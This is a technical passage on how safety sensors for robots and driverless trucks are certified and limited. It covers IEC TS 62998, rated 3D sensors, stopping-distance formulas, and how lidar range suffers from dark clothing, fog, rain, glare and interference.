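If the machine stops only when both detect the person, the probability of a miss roughly doubles instead, as it does when a scanner needs two measurements to agree.

The first calculation holds only if the two sensors miss independently. If mud on the front of the vehicle blinds both on one occasion in 10,000, the probability of a joint miss is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher than the calculated value. This may be one reason why IEC caps the performance class that two fused sensors can reach. Fusion also helps only where the two zones overlap, and if only the slower sensor detects the person, the machine reacts at that sensor's speed.

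IEC TR 62998-2, a collection of worked examples published in 2020, includes one for a mobile robot that carries mail. The robot combines three sensors and has two separate safety-related zones. The engineers begin with the robot's intended use, determine the performance class that the sensor system needs, and compare it with each sensor's limits of use. They then list the objects that the robot must detect and the physical properties that matter, and choose mounting positions so that the three sensing zones cover both safety-related zones.

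The engineers next address the environmental limits and the confidence information. They take measurements in a test setup and calculate the coverage interval from the data. Finally, they write the information that the robot's users will need.

These steps depend on one another. For example, if only one of the three sensors covers the area beside the left wheel, and its limits of use exclude heavy rain, then the whole robot has that limit, even if the other two sensors work well in heavy rain. To remove the limit, the engineers would have to move one of those two to cover that area. IEC gives similar examples for a cleaning robot and for container-handling equipment in ports.

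### Algorithms and the 2026 draft

The first assessments under the specification showed a need for more guidance on sensor technologies and algorithms, so IEC added Part 3 in 2023. It covers visible light, infrared, radar, radio tags and ultrasound, and lists effects that engineers have to analyse for each measurement method.

One example concerns cameras that send out light of varying brightness and calculate distance from the phase of the reflection. The phase repeats after every cycle, so the camera can only distinguish distances up to:

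*d_max = c / 2f*

Here *f* is the frequency at which the brightness varies. At 20 megahertz the limit is 7.5 metres. An object 9 metres away then looks the same as one 1.5 metres away, so a machine could stop for a distant wall.

Part 3 allows for learned software inside a safety-related sensor, since it has one flowchart for algorithms that engineers derive from requirements and another for algorithms based on training data. An algorithm might pick an echo out of a noisy signal, combine the measurements of two sensors, or classify an object. IEC notes that integrators can now obtain such algorithms from cloud services, and it gives guidance on using them during design, integration and maintenance.

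IEC is now turning Part 1 into a full International Standard. It sent the draft, *Varnost strojev* (Slovenian for "Safety of machinery", 2026), to national committees on 6 February 2026, and voting closed on 1 May. Two weeks later, IEC approved it for registration as a final draft, with the next milestone on 26 February 2027. The European version is due to be published on 5 September 2027, so in December 2026 manufacturers still have to work with the 2019 text.

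The draft drops the condition that existing product standards must be missing or incomplete, so it would apply wherever sensors protect people. IEC has also added requirements on harmful radiation and security vulnerabilities, and rules for models used to simulate tests.

### Which 3D sensors have a safety grade?

A few 3D sensors already have a safety rating. One is SICK's safeVisionary2, a time-of-flight camera with a three-dimensional protective field. Automation World's *First 3D Time-of-Flight Performance Level C Safety Sensor on Market* (2023) reported its launch in January 2023. The camera's safety range is 2 metres, according to Cutting Tool Engineering's *SafeVisionary2* (2023).

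Some safety sensors use radar or ultrasound instead of light. By 2021, Pilz was selling a 24-gigahertz safety radar for applications up to SIL 2 and PL d. The USi-safety ultrasonic system has outputs that meet PL d, according to Pepperl+Fuchs' *ultrasonic safety sensor*, and a sound beam with an elliptical cross-section. Engineering Update's *Rugged, Compact, Safe* adds that the system is suitable for outdoor use.

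The newest device is ADAR One, a 3D ultrasonic sensor whose certification the Norwegian company Sonair announced on 30 June 2026. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), dated the day before, rates it SIL 2, PL d and Type 3. exida assessed the sensor against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and IEC 61496-1, the general part of the series for protective sensors. The certificate does not list IEC TS 62998-1, so a new sensing technology does not necessarily need that specification to be certified.

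The table compares these devices with two flat-scanning alternatives from SICK. "Category" is the ISO 13849 term for the circuit's architecture. In Category 2, the system tests itself at intervals and may lose the safety function between tests. In Category 3, a single fault must not disable the safety function.

| Device | Detects with | Grade | Safety-related zone | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
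| SICK lidars at PL b | Laser light | PL b | Depends on the model | Below PL c, the level for the lowest laser-scanner Type |
| SICK scanGrid2 | Laser light | Type 2, PL c | One flat plane | Misses anything above or below the plane |
| SICK safeVisionary2 | Time-of-flight camera | PL c | 3D, up to 2 m | Up to four switchable sets of fields |
| Pilz safety radar | Radio waves | Up to SIL 2, PL d | Up to 4 m; 110° × 30° or 50° × 15° | Needs two sensors for Category 3 |
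| Pepperl+Fuchs USi-safety | Ultrasound | PL d, Category 3 | Elliptical sound beam | Each transducer covers only its own beam |
| Sonair ADAR One | Ultrasound | SIL 2, PL d, Category 2, Type 3 | 3D; up to 2.5 m for legs and 3 m for torsos | 0 to 50°C; response time at least 112 ms |

The scanGrid2's Type rating covers its optics, but the scanner standard has no corresponding Type for a PL b lidar, so the buyer needs other evidence that the lidar detects dark clothing.

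Sonair's ADAR One sensor can protect people only within part of its advertised range. Its data sheet, *ADAR One* (2026), gives a detection range of 4 metres and a field of view of 180 by 180 degrees. The safety function detects a leg at least 70 millimetres thick only up to 2.5 metres away within 60 degrees of straight ahead, and up to 1.5 metres away between 60 and 80 degrees. The data sheet gives no safety-rated detection beyond 80 degrees.

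An ultrasonic sensor can detect a hard cylinder 30 millimetres thick up to 3 metres away, farther than it can detect a leg more than twice as thick, probably because clothing absorbs sound. But colour does not affect ultrasonic sensing, and sound bounces off clear plastic that a laser scanner cannot detect.

exida's failure rates show where the sensor's PFH comes from. The unit is the FIT, one failure in a billion hours. Dangerous faults that the sensor detects itself account for 2,801 FIT, and those that it does not detect for 150 FIT. The share of dangerous faults that the self-tests catch is therefore:

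*2,801 / (2,801 + 150) ≈ 95%*

On average, the sensor has a dangerous fault about once in 39 years of operation, and a dangerous fault that its self-tests fail to detect about once in 760 years. The rate of undetected dangerous faults is the PFH. At 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, it is nearly twice that of the microScan3 but still well within the band for PL d.

The certificate covers one hardware version and software version 2.0.0, and the safety manual is a mandatory part of it. A robot maker who installs a later software version has to check whether the certification still applies. Like SICK's scanners, the device outputs the stop signal and the 3D point cloud separately, and Sonair lists only the stop signal as a safe output.

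### Was ADAR One the first certified 3D sensor?

SICK's safeVisionary2 came more than three years before Sonair's ADAR One. It has PL c certification and a 3D protective field, and SICK intended it for uses that included mobile robots and human-robot collaboration, as Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* explains. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* therefore overstated the case when it described the ADAR One as the first 3D sensor of any kind to be independently verified for working around people.

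ADAR One has a higher grade than the camera. It is the first 3D sensor at PL d only if the definition of "3D sensor" excludes Pilz's radar, which also monitors a volume at that level but over a much narrower vertical angle.

Knut Sandven, Sonair's chief executive, made a narrower claim in Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation*. He called it the first independent verification of a 3D sensor "using sound instead of light". That is more plausible because, although the USi-safety also uses sound and reaches PL d, Pepperl+Fuchs describes a beam with switched outputs, not a sensor that locates objects in three dimensions.

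### What an ASIL B certificate covers

Several lidars are certified under ISO 26262, which deals with hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. In July 2025 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced that the testing company SGS-TÜV had certified its ATX lidar to ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four automotive grades. Hesai also lists ISO 26262 certification for three earlier models, the Pandar128, the QT128 and the AT128.

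In its announcement of the QT128, Hesai describes functional safety for a lidar as the device's ability to detect potential faults in its own electronics and alert the driving system, which can then compensate for the fault or end automated driving. If one of the lidar's lasers failed, for instance, a strip of the point cloud would be missing, and without an alert the driving system could treat the gap as empty road.

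Unlike a warehouse robot, a car on a motorway cannot safely stop whenever a component fails, so the lidar reports the fault and the driving system determines how to respond.

ISO 26262 does not address how well a system performs when nothing is broken, so an ASIL B certificate does not establish that a lidar can detect a pedestrian in a black coat 80 metres away. The scanner standard specifies a black cylinder as a test object and allows at most one miss in 3.4 million, but ISO 26262 has no equivalent test object or limit.

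The certificate also depends on assumptions about the car. A lidar maker usually develops its product before it knows every vehicle that will use it, so it has to assume how quickly the driving system needs a warning and how the system will respond. Each carmaker must check that these assumptions hold for its vehicle. A robot builder who wants to use the lidar for a PL d safety function needs a further assessment, since an ASIL does not convert into a PL.

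### Certifying a process or a product

A company can also have its development process certified. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards from functional insufficiencies such as poor detection in fog. Hesai announced a process certification under this standard in *The First in the Global Lidar Industry*. Such a certificate attests that the company has suitable procedures for finding and reducing these hazards, but it is not a test result for a particular lidar.

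In the same announcement, Hesai describes a function that reports dirt on the lidar's window, and a way of coding each laser pulse so that the lidar can ignore light from other lidars. Both are sensible, but a carmaker would need measurements from that lidar model to find out how many pedestrians it still misses through a dirty window.

Announcements often mix process and product certificates. Hesai (2023) presented the Pandar128 as the first lidar to hold ASPICE CL2, ISO 26262 ASIL B and ISO/SAE 21434 certification together. ASPICE grades a supplier's development process, while the other two certify the product, ISO 26262 for functional safety and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity.

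A sensor "designed for" a safety certification may not have received it. The American company Ouster released its REV8 family of general-purpose 3D lidars in May 2026. RoboticsTomorrow's *Ouster Releases The REV8 OS Family* (2026) describes every model as "designed for" ASIL B, SIL 2 and PL d certifications. Ouster's product page lists the same three grades under "Engineered for functional safety". Neither source states that an independent body has issued a certificate. The design work may well make certification easier, but an assessor could still ask for changes or find a fault that the self-tests miss.

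No manufacturer of a general-purpose 3D lidar appears to have announced a SIL 2 or PL d certificate by December 2026. A buyer who is told of one can ask to see it and check that it lists the assessor, the standards, and the exact hardware and software versions.

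## How do a sensor's limits restrict what the machine can safely do?

The distance at which a vehicle's sensor reliably detects a person limits the vehicle's safe speed, because it must be able to stop within that distance. The distance depends on the sensor's optics, the person's clothes, the weather and anything between the sensor and the person. A certified sensor still has these limits, which its certificate may state.

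### Stopping inside the protective field

Imagine a driverless truck travelling at speed *v* when a person enters the far end of its protective field. For a time *t*, while the scanner, controller and brakes react, the truck continues at full speed and covers a distance of *v × t*. It then slows at a constant rate *b*. It takes *v / b* to stop, at an average speed of *v / 2*, so its braking distance is *v² / 2b*. With a margin *m* for measurement tolerance and similar supplements, the field length *L* has to satisfy:

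*v t + v² / 2b + m ≤ L*

Solving for the speed gives the fastest the truck may go:

*v_max = −b t + √(b² t² + 2b (L − m))*

The table gives the truck's highest safe speed for three field lengths, assuming a total delay of 0.28 seconds, braking at 1 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres.

| Field length | Person stands still | Person walks towards the truck at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 2.5 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
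| 5.5 m | 3.0 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| 9.0 m | 3.9 m/s | 2.6 m/s |

The 9-metre field is more than twice as long as the 4-metre one but allows only 58% more speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Each field therefore needs its own calculation. SICK's *Operating instructions S3000 Safety Laser scanner* (2025) warns integrators about this squared relationship, particularly if the truck switches between fields as its speed changes.

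The last column is lower because the person keeps walking toward the truck until it stops. In that time, a person walking at speed *w* covers *w × (t + v / b)*, and the field has to include this distance too. A truck moving at 2.5 m/s takes 2.78 seconds to stop while the person walks 4.4 metres, so the field would have to be 8.5 metres long instead of 4.0. SICK assumes that the person stands still, which is reasonable for a worker facing the truck but less so for one walking backwards with a trolley.

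Slow reactions and weak brakes also reduce the safe speed. If an integrator set the scanner to wait for ten more 30-millisecond scans before stopping the machine, so that raindrops caused fewer stops, the delay would rise to 0.58 seconds and the 4-metre field would allow only 2.2 m/s. If a wet floor reduced the braking to 0.7 m/s² instead, the limit would be 2.1 m/s.

These figures hold only if the person enters at the far end of the field. SICK notes that the scanner cannot monitor the area behind an obstacle. If a worker steps out from behind a rack 2 metres ahead of a truck travelling at 2.5 m/s, the truck will hit the worker at about 1.9 m/s, even if the scanner, brakes and field all work as planned. To stop within those 2 metres, the truck would have to pass the rack at no more than 1.6 m/s.

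The width of the field can also restrict where a truck may go. For the S3000, SICK adds 100 millimetres on each side for measurement error, 150 to protect feet, and another 200 if a retroreflector is less than a metre from the field's edge. A truck 0.8 metres wide then needs a field 1.3 metres wide, or 1.7 metres near reflectors. In a 1.5-metre aisle with reflective markers on the racks, the racks would be inside the wider field and the truck could not move.

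### Separation distances for fixed machines

When the machine is bolted to the floor, only the person's movement matters. ISO 13855 specifies how far from the danger a protective device must detect someone. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the basic formula in the 2024 edition:

*S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z*

Here *S* is the separation distance, which must be at least 100 mm. *K* is the approach speed, which is 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for arms and hands. *T* is the overall response time, from detection until the machine has stopped, including a tolerance. *D_DS* is how far a part of the body can reach past the device before the device reacts. *Z* covers measurement errors and other supplements that depend on the application.

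DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) applies the formula to a robot with a 3D sensor above it. The response time is 0.3 seconds, so a person can walk 480 millimetres before the robot stops. The position uncertainty adds 50 millimetres. DGUV also adds the size of the smallest object the sensor detects, since a body part may have to enter the zone completely before the sensor reacts.

| Smallest detectable object | Possible reach through the zone | Separation distance |
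|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 388 mm (forearm and hand) | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm (whole arm) | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | 850 mm (whole arm) | 1,580 mm |

A sensor that detects 55-millimetre objects will typically detect an upper arm, so only the forearm and hand can get through undetected. This shortens the required safety distance by almost half a metre compared with a sensor that detects only objects of 70 millimetres or more. Improving detection from 200 to 70 millimetres shortens the distance by only 130 millimetres, because the whole arm can still get through undetected.

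DGUV also tested the standard's speeds in mixed reality, with 20 people doing assembly work beside a virtual robot. Their movements supported the speeds of 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for hands. However, ISO 13855 does not cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies only to people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 4 m/s would cover 1.2 metres in DGUV's 0.3 seconds, 0.72 metres more than the calculation allows at 1,600 mm/s.

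The 2024 edition adds a formula for moving machines when the direction of the person's approach is unknown. It includes the distance *S_M* that the machine itself travels:

*S = (K × T) + D_DS + S_M + Z*

*S_M = v T − (b / 2) t_b² + (a / 2) t_r²*

Here *t_b* is the braking time, *t_r* is the control system's response time, and *a* is the machine's acceleration if it is still speeding up when the person appears. For a truck at a steady 2.5 m/s, and without a supplement for reaching, the formula gives the same 8.5 metres as before. A truck builder may not have to use the formula, because a standard for a particular kind of machine takes precedence over ISO 13855.

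### Gaps between the beams

A scanner measures only in the directions in which it sends light, and neighbouring beams spread apart with distance. The gap *s* between them is approximately the range *R* times the angle *θ* between the beams, in radians:

*s = R × θ*

A scanner's maximum range is a poor guide to how far away it can detect a leg, because the gaps between its beams widen with distance. Beams half a degree (0.0087 radians) apart are about 0.52 metres apart at 60 metres, and a person standing sideways could fit between them. A leg 70 millimetres wide can fit between the same beams from 8 metres onwards, even though the scanner may still measure a wall 60 metres away very accurately.

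With a 3D lidar, the beams spread apart both horizontally and vertically, so the number of points on an object falls with the square of the distance:

*N ≈ (width × height) / (R² × θ_h × θ_v)*

A lidar with 128 lasers spread over 45 degrees that takes 1,024 readings per laser in each turn has beams about 0.35 degrees apart, both vertically and horizontally. It places about 56 points on an adult 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide at 20 metres, 14 at 40 metres and three or four at 80 metres. If a neural network needed ten points to recognise a person, it could recognise this adult up to about 47 metres away, but a child 1 metre tall and 0.3 metres wide only up to about 28 metres.

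For a stationary scanner, the beam spacing also affects how high the builder must mount it. The S3000's 70-millimetre setting gives the longest protective field, but SICK warns that the beams may pass on either side of an ankle. The scan plane therefore has to be at least 300 millimetres above the floor, where it meets the thicker calf. At the 50-millimetre setting, the builder can mount the scanner as low as desired, but the field is shorter. On a vehicle, the 70-millimetre setting is enough at any mounting height because the scanner's movement shifts the beams across the leg.

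### Above and below the scan plane

Raising the scan plane makes it easier to crawl underneath. DGUV tested this with 43 school pupils aged at least 14, the youngest people the standard covers. When the invisible detection zone was 300 millimetres above the floor, 41 pupils could crawl beneath it. At 250 millimetres, 30 of those 41 succeeded, and at 200 millimetres only one did. DGUV reports that the current standard limits the height to 200 millimetres if the device only has to detect a whole body entering. In industry, 300 millimetres is acceptable only if a risk assessment supports it.

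SICK's *Operating instructions nanoScan3 Pro I/O* (2024) applies the 200-millimetre height limit for vehicles to every point of the scan plane, so the scanner must be aligned carefully. If a scanner mounted at 150 millimetres tilts upwards by one degree, its scan plane rises about 17 millimetres per metre. The plane exceeds the limit less than 3 metres ahead of the truck and is 307 millimetres above the floor at the end of a 9-metre field. A ramp or a heavy load at the back of the truck could cause this tilt.

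A scanner that measures in a single plane also misses objects above it. A worker bending over a pallet may have their head half a metre in front of their shins, so a tall truck that stops 0.2 metres short of the shins will already have hit the head. For such obstacles, SICK's *High-tech integration made easy* (2023) recommends the company's safeVisionary2 camera, whose 2-metre safety range would limit the truck in the example to 1.6 m/s.

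A scanner mounted on the front of the truck also has narrow areas beside it that its beams don't reach, and someone standing there could be hit as the truck starts moving. SICK therefore limits the truck's acceleration. If the bodywork keeps these areas to 70 millimetres or less and the scanner protrudes no more than 109 millimetres, the truck may reach 0.3 m/s within one second.

### Dark clothes and the lidar range equation

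The light also has to come back strongly enough for the receiver to pick it up. The lidar range equation gives the received power *P_r*:

*P_r = P_t × (ρ A η / π R²) × e^(−2αR)*

*P_t* is the power the lidar sends out, *ρ* is the fraction of it that the target reflects, *A* is the area of the receiving lens and *η* is the efficiency of the optics. The last factor accounts for light lost in the air, where *α* is the fraction lost per metre and the 2 is there because the light travels out and back.

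The equation assumes a matt target that faces the lidar and is large enough to catch the whole beam. Such a target receives nearly the same power at any distance in clear air. The power returning to the lidar falls as 1/*R²* because the target scatters the light in all directions, and the lens collects a smaller share of it from farther away.

In clear air the last factor is close to 1. If the receiver needs a certain minimum power, the maximum range is then proportional to the square root of the reflectance. Manufacturers often state the range for a target that reflects 10% of the light. The black cylinder used to certify safety scanners reflects about 1.8%, like very dark clothes. A lidar with a range of 35 metres on the 10% target therefore reaches only:

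*35 m × √(1.8 / 10) ≈ 14.8 m*

For an outdoor truck with the same delay and brakes as before, a detection distance of 35 metres would allow a speed of 8.1 m/s, while 14.8 metres would allow only 5.1 m/s. If the designer set the speed at 8.1 m/s based on the 35-metre figure, the lidar would detect a person in a black coat too late, and the truck would hit them at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h.

The range is shorter than 14.8 metres if only part of the beam hits the person. If half of the light spot misses the person's sleeve, half as much power returns and the range falls to 10.5 metres. A surface that the beam strikes at 60 degrees from the perpendicular also returns about half as much power.

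### Fog and dust

In fog, tiny water droplets absorb and scatter the light. The strength of fog is usually given as a visibility *V*, the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air. *FogDrive* (2026), a set of synthetic driving data, uses visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres for light, moderate and dense fog. From the definition, *e^(−αV)* = 0.05, which gives:

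*α ≈ 3 / V*

Putting this into the range equation gives the 35-metre lidar's range in the fog, assuming the fog weakens infrared light as much as visible light.

| Visibility | Range on 10% target | Range on 1.8% target | Truck speed for dark clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 35.0 m | 14.8 m | 5.1 m/s |
| 165 m | 23.0 m | 12.0 m | 4.6 m/s |
| 100 m | 19.5 m | 10.8 m | 4.3 m/s |
| 50 m | 14.6 m | 8.8 m | 3.9 m/s |

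In fog where a driver can make out a dark wall 50 metres away, the lidar misses a person in black at 9 metres. Its actual performance can be considerably worse, because the table includes only the light that the fog removes. Fog also reflects light back to the lidar, and this backscatter can be stronger than the echo from the person.

Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often this happens. They placed one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from an experimental lidar in an outdoor car park and used a fog machine to put patches of fog in between. The lidar recorded the full waveform, meaning the amount of light arriving in each nanosecond. An ordinary lidar keeps only the strongest peaks, typically two or three.

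The team collected 7,527 frames and sorted the recordings by how much the fog weakened the echoes from the vehicles. In the hardest group, where the echoes had less than 40% of their clear-air strength, the vehicle produced the strongest peak for only 11.6% of the beams aimed at it and one of the three strongest for 34.9%. In the easiest group, where the echoes kept at least 70% of their strength, the vehicle produced one of the three strongest peaks for 87.1% of the beams.

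By the range equation, weakening an echo to 40% would cut the range only to 63%. Most of the loss in this experiment therefore probably occurred because the fog's own echoes obscured those from the targets. The fog was artificial and the targets were cars, so the percentages don't apply directly to a pedestrian in natural fog. But people are smaller and often darker than cars, so there is little reason to expect better results for them.

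One way to handle a sensor's limits is to stop the machine when conditions exceed them. SICK states that its outdoorScan3 safety scanner stops the vehicle when visibility in fog falls below 50 metres. This keeps the vehicle from driving in conditions that the scanner cannot handle, but it may stand still for a whole foggy morning.

Dust does not always have such severe effects. *Air–Ground Collaborative Autonomous Exploration and Mapping Method for Complex Multi-Grain Pile Environments* describes a test in a working granary with about 15 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of air. The researchers measured the distance to a flat target at 1, 3, 5 and 8 metres, taking 500 frames at each distance. The lidar's typical error stayed below 20 millimetres, while a depth camera became less accurate with distance. An error of 20 millimetres would fit easily within the truck's 0.2-metre margin. But a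 flat calibration target is easier to detect than a dark trouser leg, and the test did not measure how often the lidar missed something.

### Rain and snow

Rain has less predictable effects than fog. *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy* says bad weather can create false points from drops or flakes, shorten the lidar's range, and weaken echoes from real objects. These effects do not always occur together. In *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, researchers pointed a lidar at fixed targets outdoors. On a calm day, a target 37 metres away returned 1,160 ± 40 points at a steady strength. During a short, intense shower in October 2022, the targets' echoes weakened, but the number of points rose.

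The researchers suggest that the extra points came from faint scattering at the target's surface. If a truck checked its lidar only by counting points, the check would have indicated that the lidar worked better in the rain. The truck would also have to monitor the strength of the echoes.

Artificial rain lets researchers repeat a test, but results differ between experiments. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares four earlier lidar experiments. In two, rain reduced both the number of points and the strength of the echoes. In the third, rain of 20 to 40 millimetres an hour weakened the echoes but barely changed the number of points. In the fourth, detection got worse as the rain increased but partly recovered at the heaviest setting, 120 millimetres an hour, apparently because a different set of nozzles made different drops.

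The amount of rain in a test may also differ from the setting. At one German test facility, a nominal 50 millimetres an hour was about 31, and at a French one, a setting of 175 produced about 139. Rain can also vary within a test area. Xia and colleagues measured it at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and found that it was equivalent to natural rainfall of 11.5 millimetres an hour along one path and 8.3 along another. A manufacturer that reports "tested at 50 mm/h" should therefore say where and how it measured the rain, since the rain in the lidar's path may have been much lighter.

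Data from real roads can describe the weather even less precisely. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines distance and rain as possible triggering conditions, which could expose a weakness in a system that has no fault. The study uses nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, whose validation set has 24 daytime scenes with rain. The labels do not give the rain's intensity or distinguish falling rain from a wet road. An engineer therefore cannot use a detection rate averaged over these scenes to decide at what rain intensity the truck should slow down.

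Snow also weakens echoes, scatters light back to the sensor, and can stick to it. According to *WeatherMamba*, experiments with controlled snowfall found all of these effects and false detections. A large flake near the window can look like an object in the protective field.

A truck can slow down in bad weather instead of stopping. SICK sells a module that works with a safety controller to do this for the outdoorScan3. A slower truck needs a shorter field, which contains fewer raindrops and requires less range.

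### Sunlight, dirty windows and glass

Sunlight contains infrared light at the lidar's wavelength, which arrives at random times and adds noise. When sunlight is the main source of noise, the noise grows with the square root of the sunlight's brightness. Four times as much sunlight doubles the noise, so an echo must be twice as strong to stand out. By the range equation, the range then falls by a factor of √2, from 14.8 to 10.5 metres for the person in dark clothes.

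SICK specifies the outdoorScan3 for sunlight up to 40,000 lux. Full summer sun can reach about 100,000 lux on the ground, so an integrator should find out how SICK measures the limit and whether low sun can shine straight into the scanner's window. For the indoor S3000, SICK tells users to mount the scanner where sunlight cannot dazzle it and to keep strobe and fluorescent lamps out of the scan plane. These conditions are hard to guarantee on a truck moving near an open loading door.

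Light passes through any dirt on the window twice, so a film that transmits a fraction *τ* of the light reduces the signal to *τ²* of its original value. Range depends on the square root of the signal, so it falls to *τ* times its original value. A film that transmits 80% shortens a range of 14.8 metres to 11.9. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, the same film would reduce the range from 8.8 to 7.6 metres, and the truck's safe speed from 3.9 to 3.6 m/s. A splash of mud may be worse, since it can block a few beams completely and leave the others clean.

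Clear glass reflects only about 8% of the light, mostly in one direction like a mirror, and lets nearly all the rest through. A lidar will usually detect a person behind a glass door but may miss the door. If a polished metal panel deflects the beam onto a rack and the light returns along the same path, the lidar places the rack behind the panel, where there may be nothing. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a review of sensors for automated vehicles, names glass, water, retroreflectors and highly absorbent surfaces as causes of missing or unusual echoes.

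SICK warns that a mirror-like object inside the protective field can hide part of the area behind it. Reflections can also make a sensor detect obstacles that don't exist. *Fault-Tolerant Control of AGVs via Deep Feature Enhancement and Multi-Source Verification* describes a factory vehicle whose software is designed to recognise these false obstacles. In one of four test scenes, the vehicle ignored large reflections beside it and stopped for a person ahead. Four scenes are far too few to estimate how often such software would mistake a real person for a reflection.

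### Light from other lasers

If another scanner's pulse reaches a lidar 20 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, it looks like an object 3 metres away. SICK designed the S3000 to make such interference unlikely. To rule out the unnecessary stops it can cause, SICK recommends a height difference of 100 millimetres between scanners that face each other, and 200 millimetres in some other arrangements. This works for fixed machines, but identical trucks carry their scanners at the same height, so when two meet in an aisle, each will have the other's light in its scan plane.

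Software can remove much of the interference because a stray pulse rarely appears in the same place twice. *High-Altitude Structural Landmark Perception and Crosstalk Filtering Using Multiple LiDARs* filters out points that have too few neighbours or do not persist over several frames. The researchers tested the filter over 38.8 kilometres of city streets and motorways in clear weather, using overhead signs as landmarks. They caution that in severe weather, objects more than 25 metres away may also return few points. A strict filter could then remove part of a real object along with the interference.

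Someone can also send false light deliberately, which researchers call spoofing. A false object inside the protective field makes the truck stop, which disrupts work but protects people, at least if nothing is following closely behind. Foreign light is more dangerous when it drowns out a real echo or replaces it with one from farther away. Suppose a leg is 2 metres away and the field ends at 2.5 metres. If the lidar reports only the strongest echo, and a stronger false one arrives 6 nanoseconds after the real one, the lidar will report an object at 2.9 metres and the field will appear empty.

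The scanner's PFH does not cover spoofing, because spoofing involves no component failure. Requiring several scans to agree protects better against stray pulses than against a source that repeats the same false echo on every scan.

### What a neural network cannot recover

A better neural network can make better use of weak or scattered echoes. But it cannot detect a person from lidar data in which the person left no trace. Let *h* be the probability that the network reports a person when someone is there, and *f* the probability that it reports one when nobody is. If the data are equally likely to take any given form in both cases, then for every possible network:

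*h = f*

If such a network raises a false alarm once in 10,000 frames of an empty aisle, it will also report only one in 10,000 of the people who are missing from its sensor data. More training or a larger network would not help.

The same reasoning applies when there is a slight trace. Let *D* be the largest difference between the probabilities that any set of possible readings has with and without the person. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. Then:

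*h − f ≤ D*

If *D* is 1%, a network with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 can detect the person at most 1.01% of the time. This limit applies to a single set of data. The network may detect the person in later frames if the person becomes more visible, but the truck will be closer by then.

An object can leave an indirect trace in the data. A coat that returns no measurable light still blocks the beam, so the wall behind it disappears from the data. If the truck's map shows a wall 10 metres away, the missing echoes suggest that something is in front of the wall. Fixed scanners can use a similar principle, which IEC calls reference boundary monitoring. The scanner checks that it still measures a known surface at the expected distance. The method fails if no surface is within range, as in an open yard, or if fog hides the wall.

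The limit also depends on where in the lidar the network gets its data. A network that reads the point cloud cannot recover a weak peak that an ordinary lidar has already discarded. The full waveform still contains that peak, so Ikeda and colleagues propose training networks on waveforms. They have not yet published results on how many hidden objects such a network finds. In their hardest fog, up to 65% of the beams aimed at a vehicle might have an echo to recover, but some of these echoes may be too weak to distinguish from noise.

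If a worker walks behind a pillar, tracking software can use data from earlier frames to estimate where they are and keep the truck slow. The estimate soon becomes vague, because after half a second a person walking at 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 0.8 metres of their last position. Tracking can't account for a worker who was behind the pillar from the start. The truck can then only use prior knowledge, such as a map that marks the pillar as a place where people step out. Slowing down there every time makes a collision less likely, but the truck still can't detect whether anyone is present.

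Another sensor may detect something that the lidar misses. *Multi-Sensor Person Following in Low-Visibility Scenarios* (2010) describes an experiment in which a robot stood 2 metres from a scene while the room gradually filled with artificial smoke. The distances measured by its ultrasonic sensors remained roughly stable. Radar also passes through fog much better than laser light does, but combining it with lidar does not restore clear-weather performance. *ATN3D* (2026) compares two neural networks that use both sensors to detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists. In heavy fog, their average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms, was 26% and 28% lower at long distance than at short distance.

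## Does a certified sensor make the learned perception that uses it safe?

No, because a safety scanner's certificate covers the chain from the light pulse to the stop output. A neural network takes its data from a separate output, and the certificate doesn't cover what happens to the data from there on.

### Where the certificate ends

Some of a certified scanner's readings have no safety rating even before they leave the device. SICK's *nanoScan3 Pro I/O* (2024) describes two kinds of zone that an engineer can draw around a truck: a protective field, which reaches up to 3 metres and is rated PL d, and a warning field, which reaches up to 10 metres and has no safety rating. The same laser, mirror and receiver monitor both zones, and in both the scanner only has to detect whether something is there. An integrator may use the warning field to switch on a lamp or sound a horn, but may not rely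 on it to protect anyone.

According to SICK's *Data output via UDP and TCP/IP* (2021), the data that the scanner sends over Ethernet include distances, which beams an object has interrupted, and whether the stop outputs are on or off. SICK prohibits safety-related use of all these data. A safety function can therefore rely on the stop outputs losing voltage when someone is standing in the protective field, but not on a data packet containing the same information.

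This makes sense because the two paths fail differently. SICK's *NANS3-AAAZ30AN1* (2026), a data sheet for one version of the nanoScan3, gives the same PFH as the microScan3, 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and defines the safe state after a fault as at least one stop output being off. A stream of distances has no such state, so if it stops arriving, the truck brakes only if someone has programmed it to. An engineer can't use the 8 × 10⁻⁸ figure for a safety function that runs through the data output.

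Perception software can receive incomplete data even when the scanner works correctly. One scan is often too large for a single packet, so the scanner splits it into several and the receiving software reassembles them. If a 275-degree scan takes three packets and the second is lost, the software has no readings for roughly 90 degrees. It can fill the gap with out-of-date readings from the previous scan, or leave it empty, in which case a later program may treat it as free space.

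A manufacturer could in principle build a sensor with safety-rated distance data, since IEC TS 62998-1 allows for measurements that include confidence information. The rating would cover the data entering the neural network, but not the network's output.

### How software can lose a person

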